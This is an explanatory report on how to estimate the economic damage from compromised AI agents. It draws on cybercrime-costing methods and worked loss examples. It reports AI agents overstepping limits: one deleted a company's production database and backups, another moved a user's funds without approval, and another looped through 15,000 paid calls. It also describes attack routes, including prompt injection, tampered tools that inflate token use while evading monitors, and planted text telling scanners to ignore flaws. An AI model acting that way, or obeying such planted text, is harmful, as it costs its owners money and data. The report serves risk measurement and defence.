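# Estimating the economic damage from compromised AI agents

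## AI agents, how they are compromised, and why loss figures are disputed

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools such as email, payments, code or databases, with little or no human approval of each step. A compromised agent is one that an outside party has hijacked or misdirected. Its owner, and other people who deal with it, can lose money, data or working time as a result. Insurers, regulators and security managers want to know how much, but nobody has a reliable total. Researchers who study the cost of cybercrime have worked on the same problem for years and have produced usable methods and some well-known failures.

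The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* of a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, adds that the system forms its own plans and acts with limited or no oversight. Under either description, a chatbot that can run code and email the result to someone is an agent, but one that only answers questions is not.

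### What agents can do with money, code and records

Agents already buy goods from online shops, and payment companies expect them to pay business invoices next, but the sums are still small. Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October and expected to double that number within months, yet its chief executive told investors that the business would remain "very small" through 2027. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Research that Mastercard cited in July put the agents' share at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, which implies that the average agent purchase is about half as large as the average online purchase. Some analysts expect a market of up to $5 trillion by 2030, and others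 expect a tiny fraction of that. Multiplying the same loss rate by these forecasts therefore produces loss estimates that differ just as widely.

Major US banks have been finding and removing outside AI agents that act inside customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). In November, JPMorgan Chase began blocking agents that shop with card details customers have given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Banks therefore never approved some of the activity at risk and may not see it.

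Coding agents work in the same environments as human programmers, where they can change and run software. Companies also build their own agents and connect them to inboxes, files and customer databases. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, and some hand parts of a job to other agents.

### Four routes to compromise

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. This works because the underlying model does not clearly separate its owner's instructions from the outside material it processes. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email containing hidden instructions for an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

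Stolen credentials are a much older problem. A thief with the right password or access key can give an agent orders as if he were its owner. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, points out in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that retailers tend to check a customer's identity only when the customer opens an account, so they cannot tell who is behind a later order.

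Agents also depend on tools and software components that other people write. An attacker who tampers with one of these can reach every agent that uses it. The tool may run the attacker's code, and its output, which goes straight into the model's working context, may contain planted instructions.

Finally, an attacker can poison an agent's memory with false information, and the agent may act on it long after the original source has disappeared. The resulting losses are hard to count because they can occur months after the attack, with no obvious link to it.

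A hijacked agent is one whose actions an outsider controls. A misdirected agent still pursues its owner's task but acts on false or planted information. Mistakes that no outsider provoked are accidents and belong in a separate count, as do attacks in which criminals use their own agents against someone else's systems.

The damage depends heavily on what the owner has allowed the agent to do. The same planted text may do far more harm through an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords than through one with a few narrow tools. Some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A purchasing agent usually has all three, since it holds payment details, reads strangers' web pages and sends money out.

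### A purchasing agent pays the wrong party

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an AI agent to reorder supplies and asks it to buy $20,000 worth of packaging film from the usual supplier. The agent searches the web and finds a fraudster's page that imitates the supplier's site and gives new bank details. It sends the payment to that account, files the confirmation and reports that the task is complete. The agent was misdirected, meaning that it carried out its owner's task using false information. Nobody stole a password or broke into a computer system.

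The story is invented, but fake online shops are common. Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and shopping agents often cannot tell the difference, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, published the day before Black Friday in 2026.

Several parties could notice that something has gone wrong, and each would write down something different.

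| Party | What they might notice | What they might record |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's staff | The film never arrives | A late delivery, a write-off or a fraud |
| The real supplier | A complaint about an order it never received | Probably nothing |
| The bank or card company | A payment to an unfamiliar account | A disputed payment, if the customer disputes it |
| The agent's developer | An odd page in the trace (the log of the agent's messages and tool calls), if anyone looks | A security report, perhaps with no sum attached |
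| The insurer | A claim, if the policy covers it | A crime or cyber claim |
| The police | A complaint, if the firm makes one | Payment fraud |

None of these entries need mention a compromised agent, and the bank may not record the loss as fraud at all. Painter told Kiplinger that banks view a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised an AI to act. The magazine found only one card provider, American Express, that protects customers against incorrect purchases by agents. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from many kinds of unauthorised transfer, but the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade body, concluded after a symposium that existing consumer protection rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. If a bank classes the payment as authorised, the loss stays with the customer and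 probably never enters the bank's fraud figures.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reported that six banks asked in September for shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer told the agent to do. With such a record, a bank could begin to separate a misdirected purchase from one the customer merely regrets.

### Why cybercrime losses are hard to count

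Victims of computer crime often do not know they are victims, because a thief who copies a design, for example, leaves the original in place. Those who do find out have reasons to keep quiet, including regulatory fines and damage to their reputation. *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, a 2011 report by the British security consultancy Detica with the UK Cabinet Office, describes both problems. At the time, no rule required citizens or companies to report that they had been victims or how much it had cost them. The problem persists, and Surnow judges in *Who Pays?*, a 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the business costs companies report after ransomware attacks are likely to be underestimates.

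People who publish loss totals often have something to gain from large ones. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues counted over 100 sources of data but still found the statistics insufficient and fragmented. Some errors were innocent, such as sampling bias in surveys, while others were intentional, with security vendors and government agencies "playing up threats". Persistent over-reporting of phishing websites and distinct attackers also led some police forces to believe that the problem was too diffuse to tackle, when a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents.

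Norton, which sells security software, put the cost of cybercrime at $388 billion. Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims* broke that figure down into $114 billion in cash, either stolen or spent on putting things right, and $274 billion that represented the victims' own valuation of the time they had lost. Other totals ranged from $100 billion to the $1 trillion that an AT&T executive gave a US Senate committee in 2009. The $1 trillion referred to criminals' revenues and Norton's figure to victims' costs, so the two could differ and both be right.

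### The £27 billion estimate

Detica's report became the standard example of a disputed total. It estimated that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP, with companies bearing £21 billion of that. The largest item, at £9.2 billion, was the theft of intellectual property, meaning business secrets such as designs and product specifications.

To reach the £9.2 billion, Detica took each industry's contribution to the economy and multiplied it by a series of fractions:

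loss = value added × share due to intellectual property × share stolen × share that thieves can exploit × effect on the owner's revenue

Because the estimate multiplies its factors together, an error in one changes the total by the same proportion. If the true share stolen were half of what Detica assumed, the £9.2 billion would become £4.6 billion. Detica based that share on how strongly thieves would be motivated to steal in each industry, and conceded that it "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence". Its best case assumed that thieves took very little, and its worst case that they took most of what was worth stealing.

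Other parts of the total had a similar basis. One of Detica's two calculations for identity theft multiplied reported incidents by their average cost, then scaled up the result on the assumption that victims report only one case in fifteen. That assumption accounts for fourteen of every fifteen pounds in the estimate. Detica's second method and an earlier estimate by the fraud-prevention body CIFAS gave similar answers, but Detica used CIFAS's data in its own calculations, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

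Critics responded within hours. *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011), a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, observed that 60% of the total came from intellectual property theft and espionage, and that Detica had published neither the probabilities of theft nor its reasons for choosing them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Government’s £27bn cyber crime figure slammed as 'sales promotion exercise'*, Peter Sommer of the London School of Economics complained of "fake precision". He thought the whole report was geared to areas in which BAE Systems, the defence company that owned Detica, had services to sell.

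Detica was more careful than its critics sometimes acknowledged. It disclosed its commercial interest and called its results an illustrative guide, not accurate estimates. Its technical director later defended the work as a "first effort" in Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica*. The Cabinet Office's public announcement, *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011), kept little of this caution and opened by stating that the overall cost "is £27 billion per year".

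The critics showed that nobody outside Detica could check the figure, though not that the true figure was lower. For a government deciding how to spend money, an uncheckable figure is nearly as bad as an inflated one. Sir Mark Welland, chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, then asked Anderson and colleagues to set out which figures are known, which can reasonably be estimated and which can only be guessed. Their 2012 study, written in response, separated criminals' earnings, victims' direct losses, society's indirect losses and spending on defence. It recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals.

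Rough totals may still be worth publishing. Experts consulted by Communications of the ACM argued that an organisation that repeats the same method will at least see trends. That works if the errors stay roughly constant from year to year, but for agents they probably will not, because the number of agents and reporting habits are both changing quickly.

### Which total, and for which decision

An estimator first has to specify which losses the total includes, who bears them, what period it covers and what decision it is meant to inform, since different decisions require quite different numbers.

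An insurer needs to estimate how much it will pay out on its policies in the coming year, and roughly how much it would pay in the worst year. If the manufacturer's policy covers the fraud with a $5,000 deductible, the insurer's loss on the packaging film is $15,000 rather than $20,000, and the insurer can ignore losses at uninsured firms. Trout and colleagues warn that most agent risk is now "silent coverage", which means it falls under cyber and liability policies whose prices don't account for it. Past claims will be a poor guide to future ones because, by their account, the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Several of these authors work for insurers, and the lead author works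 for a company that underwrites AI risk. They too have a commercial interest, although an insurer loses money if it prices the risk too low.

Surnow notes that US law has not settled whether the provider of an AI model is liable for what the model does. A regulator deciding who should pay needs to know the losses of both people who chose to use an agent and people who didn't, so a figure that covered only the owners of agents would be of limited help.

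Whether a safeguard is worth its price depends on how much it would reduce losses, which even an accurate national total does not show. Suppose a company expects to lose $50,000 a year through compromised agents, and a safeguard costing $30,000 a year would halve that loss. The company should not buy it, because it would save only $25,000. If the same incidents also cost its customers and suppliers $20,000 a year, and the safeguard would halve that too, the combined saving would be $35,000, and a government would have reason to require the safeguard or help pay for it.

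## What counts as damage

Estimating the losses from compromised agents first requires deciding which costs to count. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to send him $10,000. The agent's owner loses that money plus some staff time, and other companies that hear about the theft may then buy security software. Adding the attacker's gain to the owner's loss would count the stolen money twice. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2012 by sorting the costs of cybercrime into categories, which need few changes to cover agents.

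### The categories

Detica's report grouped costs under four headings: costs in anticipation of crime, costs as a consequence of it, costs in response to it, and indirect costs. Anderson and colleagues rejected these headings because the "consequence" one mixed victims' losses, which are in principle accurately measurable, with effects such as weaker competitiveness, which are much harder to assess. They instead separated direct from indirect losses and counted the criminals' takings separately.

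| Measure | Definition in the 2012 study | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | The gross receipts from a crime, without deducting the criminal's lawful business expenses | Money a hijacked agent sends to an attacker, or the price the attacker gets for data it hands over |
| Direct loss | Losses, damage or other suffering that the victim feels as a consequence of the crime | Stolen money, investigation and repair, staff time, work the agent failed to do |
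| Indirect loss | Losses and missed opportunities that society bears because a type of crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds | Work that firms keep doing by hand because they fear attacks on agents |
| Defence cost | The cost of prevention, including inconvenience and missed opportunities | Security tools, staff who approve an agent's payments, and delays while it waits for them |
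| Cost to society | Direct losses plus indirect losses plus defence costs | The same sum |

The cost to society excludes criminal revenue because direct losses already include the stolen money. Criminal revenue is still worth recording because it shows how much attackers stand to gain, but it is a poor guide to damage. Anderson and colleagues compare cybercriminals to thieves who earn a little cash by stealing copper wire from railway signals but cause tens of thousands in repair costs. Similarly, an attacker may earn nothing from making an agent delete its owner's database.

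Some costs are hard to classify or price. The definition of direct loss covers distress, but Anderson and colleagues generally disregarded it because it is hard to measure and victims usually cannot sue for it. Lost time is only a little easier to measure. They cite a US survey in which victims of identity theft needed more than 300 hours to repair the damage in 2004 but 68 hours in 2009, and they caution that only 203 victims took part.

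They also treat the clean-up of botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, as an indirect loss, because one botnet can serve many different crimes. A tampered tool that thousands of agents use would be similar. But each owner who cleaned up after it would naturally call the expense a direct loss, so an estimator needs to choose one category and keep to it.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses the same words differently. It defines direct costs as money that goes to criminals, puts investigation and repair under "response", and classes business interruptions as indirect. It leaves indirect costs out of its total because they are so hard to estimate. If a hijacked agent stops a warehouse from shipping goods for two days, the lost work is a direct loss under the 2012 definitions, but the 2026 total would exclude it.

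### Findings from 2012 and 2019

Anderson and colleagues grouped crimes by how much the internet had changed them. Traditional crimes that now go through computers, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. The estimates were too rough for the choice of currency to matter. Transitional crimes, such as payment card fraud, are older crimes whose methods changed substantially when they moved online. They cost each citizen a few pounds a year according to the paper's abstract, and a few tens of pounds according to its conclusion. Common new crimes, such as selling fake antivirus software, earned criminals only tens of pence or cents per citizen, and all the new crimes together might have earned them a couple of dollars per citizen.

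Defence costs followed the opposite pattern. Preventing and punishing tax and welfare fraud cost much less than fraudsters stole. For card fraud, defence costs roughly matched the losses, while shoppers and merchants gave up business worth several times more because they feared fraud. For the new crimes, indirect losses and defence costs came to at least ten times what the criminals earned.

Spending on defense can far exceed what criminals earn, as it did with spam. The botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. That $1 billion bought protection against all spam, not only this botnet's third, but even a third of it is more than $120 for every dollar the botnet earned.

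Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their estimates because they feared people would quote the totals without the caveats. Their figures for new crimes in the UK came to less than the figure for online card fraud alone. Many of their other figures were far larger than the one for card fraud, and these were often extremely rough.

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, repeated the earlier study after seven years in which phones had replaced PCs for most consumers and many services had moved to the cloud. The costs per citizen had barely changed: low hundreds of dollars for traditional crimes, tens of dollars for payment fraud, tens of cents for new computer crimes, and tens of dollars for defence. Victim surveys had by then confirmed an earlier guess that about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled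 in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Losses from agents could likewise rise every year while each agent became safer, so a total means little without a measure of exposure, such as the amount of money agents handle.

Individual crimes changed much more than the overall pattern. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the study's authors, cites FBI figures for business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. The figures rose from $226 million in 2014 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2018.

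*Research Redux* (Woods, 2023), an article for the cyber insurer Coalition, describes weaknesses in the 2019 study. The study's estimate for ransomware, "well over $10 million", relied on data from 2017 or earlier, and soon afterwards a wave of attacks on companies led to claims in the billions. The study also lacked good data on business interruption and lawsuits, which are among an insurer's largest costs. Woods also observed that the averages depend on how one groups the crimes, since business email compromise could count as either payment fraud or a new computer crime.

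That last objection matters a great deal for agents. The purchasing agent that paid a fraudster for packaging film was deceived by something very like business email compromise. The 2012 results would suggest defence costs about equal to the losses if this were classed as payment fraud, but indirect and defence costs at least ten times the criminals' earnings if it were classed as new computer crime. Neither ratio comes from evidence about agents, so neither is a reliable basis for estimating damage from them.

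Clayton concluded in 2019 that defence cost more than cybercrime itself, but it is unclear whether this is still true. Lukosiute and colleagues put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), of which defence accounts for only $100 billion. However, their total includes much ordinary fraud carried out over the internet, and it covers spending on defence but not inconvenience. British businesses seem to fit the older pattern. The trade magazine Professional Security, citing the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, reported that businesses in England and Wales spent about £3.6 billion in a year on defence against fraud, compared with £0.8 billion in losses to fraudsters and lost output.

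### Stolen money and resources used up

A transfer, such as a theft or an insurance payment, moves money from one party to another without destroying it. An investigator's time is lost, because a week spent tracing a hijacked agent's payments can't be spent on anything else.

For the same reason, one party's loss may be much larger than society's. In 2010, 14% of UK consumers said in a Eurostat survey that security concerns had kept them from buying goods or services online. Online retail sales were £27 billion at the time, but Anderson and colleagues estimated the cost of this lost confidence at perhaps $700 million, because most of these people would have bought the same things in ordinary shops. They counted a loss mostly because shopping online makes it easier to search for goods. If a company cancels its agent after an attack and hires a clerk, the agent's developer loses a customer,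 but society loses only the advantage the agent had over the clerk.

Whether to subtract the thief's gain from the victim's loss is more contentious. The argument for subtracting it is that the money still exists, and the thief will spend some of it on lawful goods and services. Smith (2008), in a set of teaching examples called *Public Sector Economics Example Bank*, describes the theft itself as "simply a transfer" and counts as genuine costs the trouble of replacing what was stolen, the cost of insurance, the psychological harm and the fear of crime. On this view, counting all the stolen money as a loss to the country exaggerates how much poorer the country has become.

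The British Home Office's *The economic and social costs of crime* (2000) acknowledges that theft, strictly speaking, transfers value from the victim to the criminal, but it counts stolen property as a cost because the victim did not want the transfer and the property has left the legal economy. It excludes insurance payouts, since both parties agreed to the policy, but includes the cost of the staff and offices that insurers need to handle claims. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) follow the same rules in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*. They estimate that a computer misuse offence against an individual costs £750 on average, including £0 for the response by police and courts. The zero partly reflects missing data, because the police cost data dated from 2006 to 2007 and had no category for cybercrime.

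There are other reasons not to subtract the thief's gain from the damage. Thieves put their own time and equipment into stealing, which produces nothing of value, and the proceeds can pay for further crimes. If the thief is abroad, the victim's country has lost the money even if the world as a whole has not.

The law also affects whose gains count. Anderson and colleagues cite a Dutch government study that found a net social gain from downloading pirated entertainment, because consumers gained two dollars in value for each dollar the music industry lost. They were willing to consider the downloaders' gain partly because copying by individuals was a civil matter, not a crime, in most countries. An estimator can avoid much of this argument by reporting stolen money separately from resources used up, so that readers can subtract the thief's gain if they want to.

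### A $100,000 payment

Suppose an attacker hijacks a company's payments agent and makes it send $100,000 to an account he controls. The bank freezes $40,000 of it and returns it to the company. The company spends $20,000 investigating and loses $15,000 of output while the agent is out of service.

- Criminal revenue: $100,000 − $40,000 = $60,000
- The victim's loss: $60,000 + $20,000 + $15,000 = $95,000
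- Resources used up: $20,000 + $15,000 = $35,000

A news report might give the loss as $100,000, the amount that left the account, or as $135,000 if the reporter added the other costs but did not subtract the recovery. Adding criminal revenue to the victim's loss would give $155,000 and count $60,000 twice.

The source of the returned $40,000 also matters. If the attacker had already withdrawn everything and the bank refunded the company from its own funds, the company's accounts would look the same, but the attacker would be $40,000 richer and the bank $40,000 poorer.

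| | Bank recovers $40,000 from the attacker's account | Bank refunds $40,000 from its own funds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Company's loss | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| Bank's loss | $0 | $40,000 |
| Direct losses of company and bank | $95,000 | $135,000 |
| Resources used up | $35,000 | $35,000 |

Refunds of this kind are common in Britain, where payment companies must reimburse many people who were tricked into sending money to scammers. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), victims got back 88% of covered losses in the rules' first year, but the stolen money still went to organised criminals. An estimate based on victims' losses after refunds would therefore miss most of what these criminals took.

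Insurance moves the loss in the same way. If the company's insurer pays it $50,000, the company's loss falls to $45,000 and the insurer bears the other $50,000. The total stays at $95,000, apart from the cost of processing the claim.

The $35,000 also depends on the assumptions that the investigators would otherwise have done equally valuable work and that nobody else made up the lost output. If a competitor with spare capacity filled the company's orders, society would lose less than $15,000, because part of the company's loss would be the competitor's gain.

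### Inflated computing bills

An attacker can also cost an agent's owner money by making the agent produce far more tokens than its task requires. Most owners pay for an AI model by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, showed how to do this through a tool. They altered tool servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that a simple request appeared to need several steps. At each step the agent had to write out a long list of numbers, and if it shortened the list, the server requested it again. The server returned the correct result only after the last step. The owner usually got the right answer, so they had little reason to suspect anything.

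They tested six models on two standard sets of tool-using tasks. The largest increase was 658-fold, from an average of 87 output tokens per query to 57,255. The model with the smallest increase, about 66-fold, produced even more tokens under attack (85,037), but it normally used 1,298. The 658-fold figure is therefore high in large part because the other model normally wrote so little.

The financial damage per query is small. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the extreme case raises the cost of a query from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. Over 100,000 queries, the bill would rise from $87 to about $57,000. The true increase would be somewhat larger because Zhou and colleagues counted only the text the agent wrote, and the agent also has to read more text as the exchange grows.

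These attacks may not work as well outside the laboratory, because the experiments ran in an emulator, on tasks that normally needed a single tool. Safety monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped the cost, so an owner who sets such a limit knows the most that an attack can add to the bill.

Criminal revenue from this could be zero, while the owner's direct loss is the entire extra bill. Society probably loses less. If the model's provider charges $57,000 for computing that costs $20,000 to supply, the remaining $37,000 is a transfer from the owner to the provider. If the provider waives the bill, the owner loses nothing and the provider loses $20,000.

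Estimates of the cost of telephone fraud depend on how the stolen calls are priced. Criminals used to break into companies' phone systems and sell calls at the companies' expense, and an industry body put the worldwide cost at $4.96 billion in 2011. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether that figure was based on wholesale or retail prices, and noted that the companies could often negotiate their bills down.

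An attack can also slow other people's work. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an unrelated job on the same hardware ran at roughly half its normal speed. Such a delay is a direct loss to whoever is running the job, but it would not appear on the agent owner's bill.

### Data exposed but not yet misused

If a hijacked agent sends 10,000 customer records to a stranger, the customers may lose nothing for months. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that most data thieves want personal information to sell for use in fraud, so the resulting harm typically comes later and falls on consumers rather than on the organisation that lost the data.

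On the day of the leak, the direct loss consists of costs such as investigating it, informing customers and replacing passwords. Any later fraud is a forecast. If 1% of the 10,000 records led to a fraud with an average loss of $500, the expected loss would be:

10,000 × 0.01 × $500 = $50,000

The 1% is the weak point of the forecast, because a person whose bank account is emptied may be unable to tell which leak supplied the details. An estimator should keep the forecast separate from recorded losses and replace it with actual losses as they become known. The price criminals pay for the records can't replace this calculation, because it measures criminal revenue rather than customers' potential losses.

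### Losses prevented

Security companies and banks often publish figures for the losses they have prevented, and these can be far larger than any recorded loss. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reported that Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, claimed to have prevented $10.53 billion in losses, including $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026.

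The Block reported that the $10.53 billion covered the first two quarters of 2025, but those dates are probably a mistake. They would imply more than $5 billion a quarter, well over twice the figure for early 2026, whereas spreading the total over the five quarters to March 2026 gives an average of $2.1 billion a quarter.

Even with the right dates, the $1.98 billion, or about $86 per attempt, would equal the losses prevented only if every attempt would otherwise have succeeded. Many scams fail because the target ignores them. If the exchange counts each attempt, a thief who tries five times to move the same $1,000 may add $5,000 to the total. By contrast, Binance said it had helped recover $12.8 million in 48,000 cases. That is less than 1% of the amount it claimed to have protected in early 2026, but it counts only money that had already been lost.

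A case from 2010 shows how far attempted theft can exceed actual losses. The FBI said that a gang using the Zeus malware, which steals bank login details, tried to take $220 million and took $70 million. The banks' defences prevented at most the remaining $150 million in losses, and perhaps much less, since some of the transfers might have failed anyway.

Estimating the losses a defence prevented requires knowing what would have happened without it. Binance came closer to this by comparing its card fraud rates with industry benchmarks. It said its systems had contributed to rates 60% to 70% below the benchmarks, but its customers may differ from those the benchmarks cover. A better test would be to switch a safeguard on for a random half of accounts and compare losses between the two halves.

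Companies that sell protection for agents could easily make similar claims. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 planted instructions, each telling an agent to pay out $1,000. The seller might advertise $1 million in losses prevented. If only 5% of those instructions would have got past the agent's other safeguards, the filter saved its customers $50,000. If the attackers took $20,000 from other people instead, the filter reduced total losses by $30,000, before subtracting its price and the cost of any legitimate payments it blocked.

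## Which incidents count, and how much of the loss the agent caused

An estimator must decide which incidents to include, as well as which costs. An agent can run up a large bill without any attacker, and criminals can rob a company that uses agents without involving those agents. When an attack does involve an agent, the agent may be only one of several things that went wrong. Decisions about such cases can change a total far more than errors in measuring any one loss. In October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with some help from one of its internal AI tools, and a total that includes this theft will be far larger than one that leaves it out.

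### A case definition

An incident counts as the compromise of an AI agent if it meets all of these conditions:

1. An AI agent took at least one action through a tool, such as sending a payment or running code.
2. An outsider deliberately brought about that action, either by controlling the agent or by deceiving it.
3. The agent was working for someone other than the outsider.
4. Somebody suffered a loss as a result.

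The fourth condition excludes security tests. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. The testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and the assistant copied confidential code to an account they controlled. A criminal could have done the same, but nobody lost anything in the test.

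The second condition is hard to apply to ordinary sales exaggeration. An agent that overpays for a mediocre printer after reading a boastful product page has acted on false information, but few people would call it compromised. An estimator could use the legal test for fraud to decide which deceptions count.

One case in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) clearly meets the definition. An attacker broke into a software company and hijacked an AI coding assistant's session on a developer's computer. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had tampered with. The attacker used that package to steal access tokens and spread a self-copying program to about 100 of the company's code repositories, where it collected passwords and product source code. Another employee later installed an infected package from the company's own collection. Mandiant did not estimate the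 financial loss.

Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, sorts the risks from agents into three channels: criminals use agents to attack, attackers compromise other people's agents, and legitimate agents do harm because they have too much freedom or unclear goals. Koch sensibly advises companies to defend against all three, but only attacks on other people's agents meet the conditions above for inclusion in a loss estimate.

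### An accounting agent that nobody attacked

The $50,000 bill in Pogorelec's headline also comes from Mandiant's report. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the incident in detail. A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, at an average of about $3 each, and disrupting live business transactions.

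This was an accident, since there was no attacker, so the $50,000 belongs in a separate count. It would count as a loss from a compromised agent if a criminal had planted the corrupted value to set off the loop. An estimator could not tell the two cases apart from the bill alone. The tampered tools that Zhou and colleagues built also made agents repeat expensive work, and anyone attacked this way would at first see only an unusually high charge. An estimator therefore needs to know where the bad input came from, and should list cases of unknown origin separately.

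Decent arguments support counting accidents and attacks together. The owner loses $50,000 either way, and a spending limit would have helped in both cases. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, adds that testing the accounting agent against attackers would not have found the fault, because the fault did not involve an attacker.

Past accidents are a better guide to future accidents than past attacks are to future attacks, because a criminal who finds a profitable trick will repeat it until someone stops him. Nobody deliberately repeats an accident, such as a corrupted record that sends an agent into an expensive loop. A combined figure would hide a rise in attacks if agents were becoming more reliable at the same time. Publishing two figures avoids this, and anyone who wants the total can add them.

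### Cyera's 188 cases

Recorded accidents are so numerous that including them would greatly inflate a count of attacks. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used an AI model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

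The 156 cases left after subtracting 188 from 344 did not necessarily involve attackers. Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 as cases of direct harm without an attacker, so the remainder could include cases with neither an attacker nor direct harm. Elsewhere they describe the same 188 as cases that involved companies' live systems. Their categories also add up to 218 rather than 188, with 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. Some cases may belong to two categories, or the categories may cover part of the wider group of 344, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference.

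Only 19 of the 137 damage cases were financial. Three were bills of $47,000 each from agents stuck in loops, and because the sums are identical, some may be retellings of one incident. Another agent spent $4,200 in three hours. A trading agent lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, but that loss can't be added to a total without knowing how much it started with. Deletion was by far the most common type of damage, with 65 cases. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Recovery took more than two days, and some data was permanently lost. This must have cost the company and its customers a lot, but the study doesn't give an amount.

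Several of the cases might not belong even in a count of accidents. One agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency worth roughly a dollar a unit, from a user's spot wallet to the same user's futures wallet without approval, but the user still owned the money. A Sears customer-service chatbot was linked to the exposure of 3.7 million customer records, apparently through a publicly accessible database, which could have leaked them whether or not a chatbot used it.

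### A code review that missed a flaw

According to *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical flaw in how some components interacted, and attackers used the flaw to steal over $100 million in bitcoin.

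The monitor lists the theft as an AI incident because the failure to find the flaw "directly contributed to the harm". An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views. The theft does not count under the case definition, because the reviewing tools missed the flaw without any outsider hijacking or deceiving them.

It isn't clear that using AI made matters worse. The AI review did not create the flaw, and if Coinkite would otherwise have released the software without a review, the thieves would have found the same flaw. If the company would otherwise have hired a human expert who would have spotted it, relying on AI cost its users $100 million. Any estimate of the damage AI caused has to depend on which of these is true, though the monitor's label does not.

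Such a case would fall within the definition if attackers had compromised the scanner, for example by hiding text in the program that tells the scanner to ignore a flaw. If the scanner ignores the flaw as a result, they have compromised it. Mandiant reports that a criminal group known as TeamPCP used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and AI security scanners. An estimator who reads only that "an AI review missed the flaw" can't tell whether attackers manipulated the scanner or it failed to detect the flaw without interference.

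### Criminals with their own agents, and stolen accounts

Criminals also run agents themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. They did what the person running them wanted, so the third condition excludes the case. The loss is ordinary cybercrime, though AI may have made it larger.

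The OECD's monitor uses a wider definition here too. *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (OECD, 2026) classes attacks by criminals' agents as AI incidents because the use of an AI system led directly to harm. That suits a monitor meant to record every kind of harm from AI, but treating its entries as a list of compromised agents would include many cases in which the victim had no agent.

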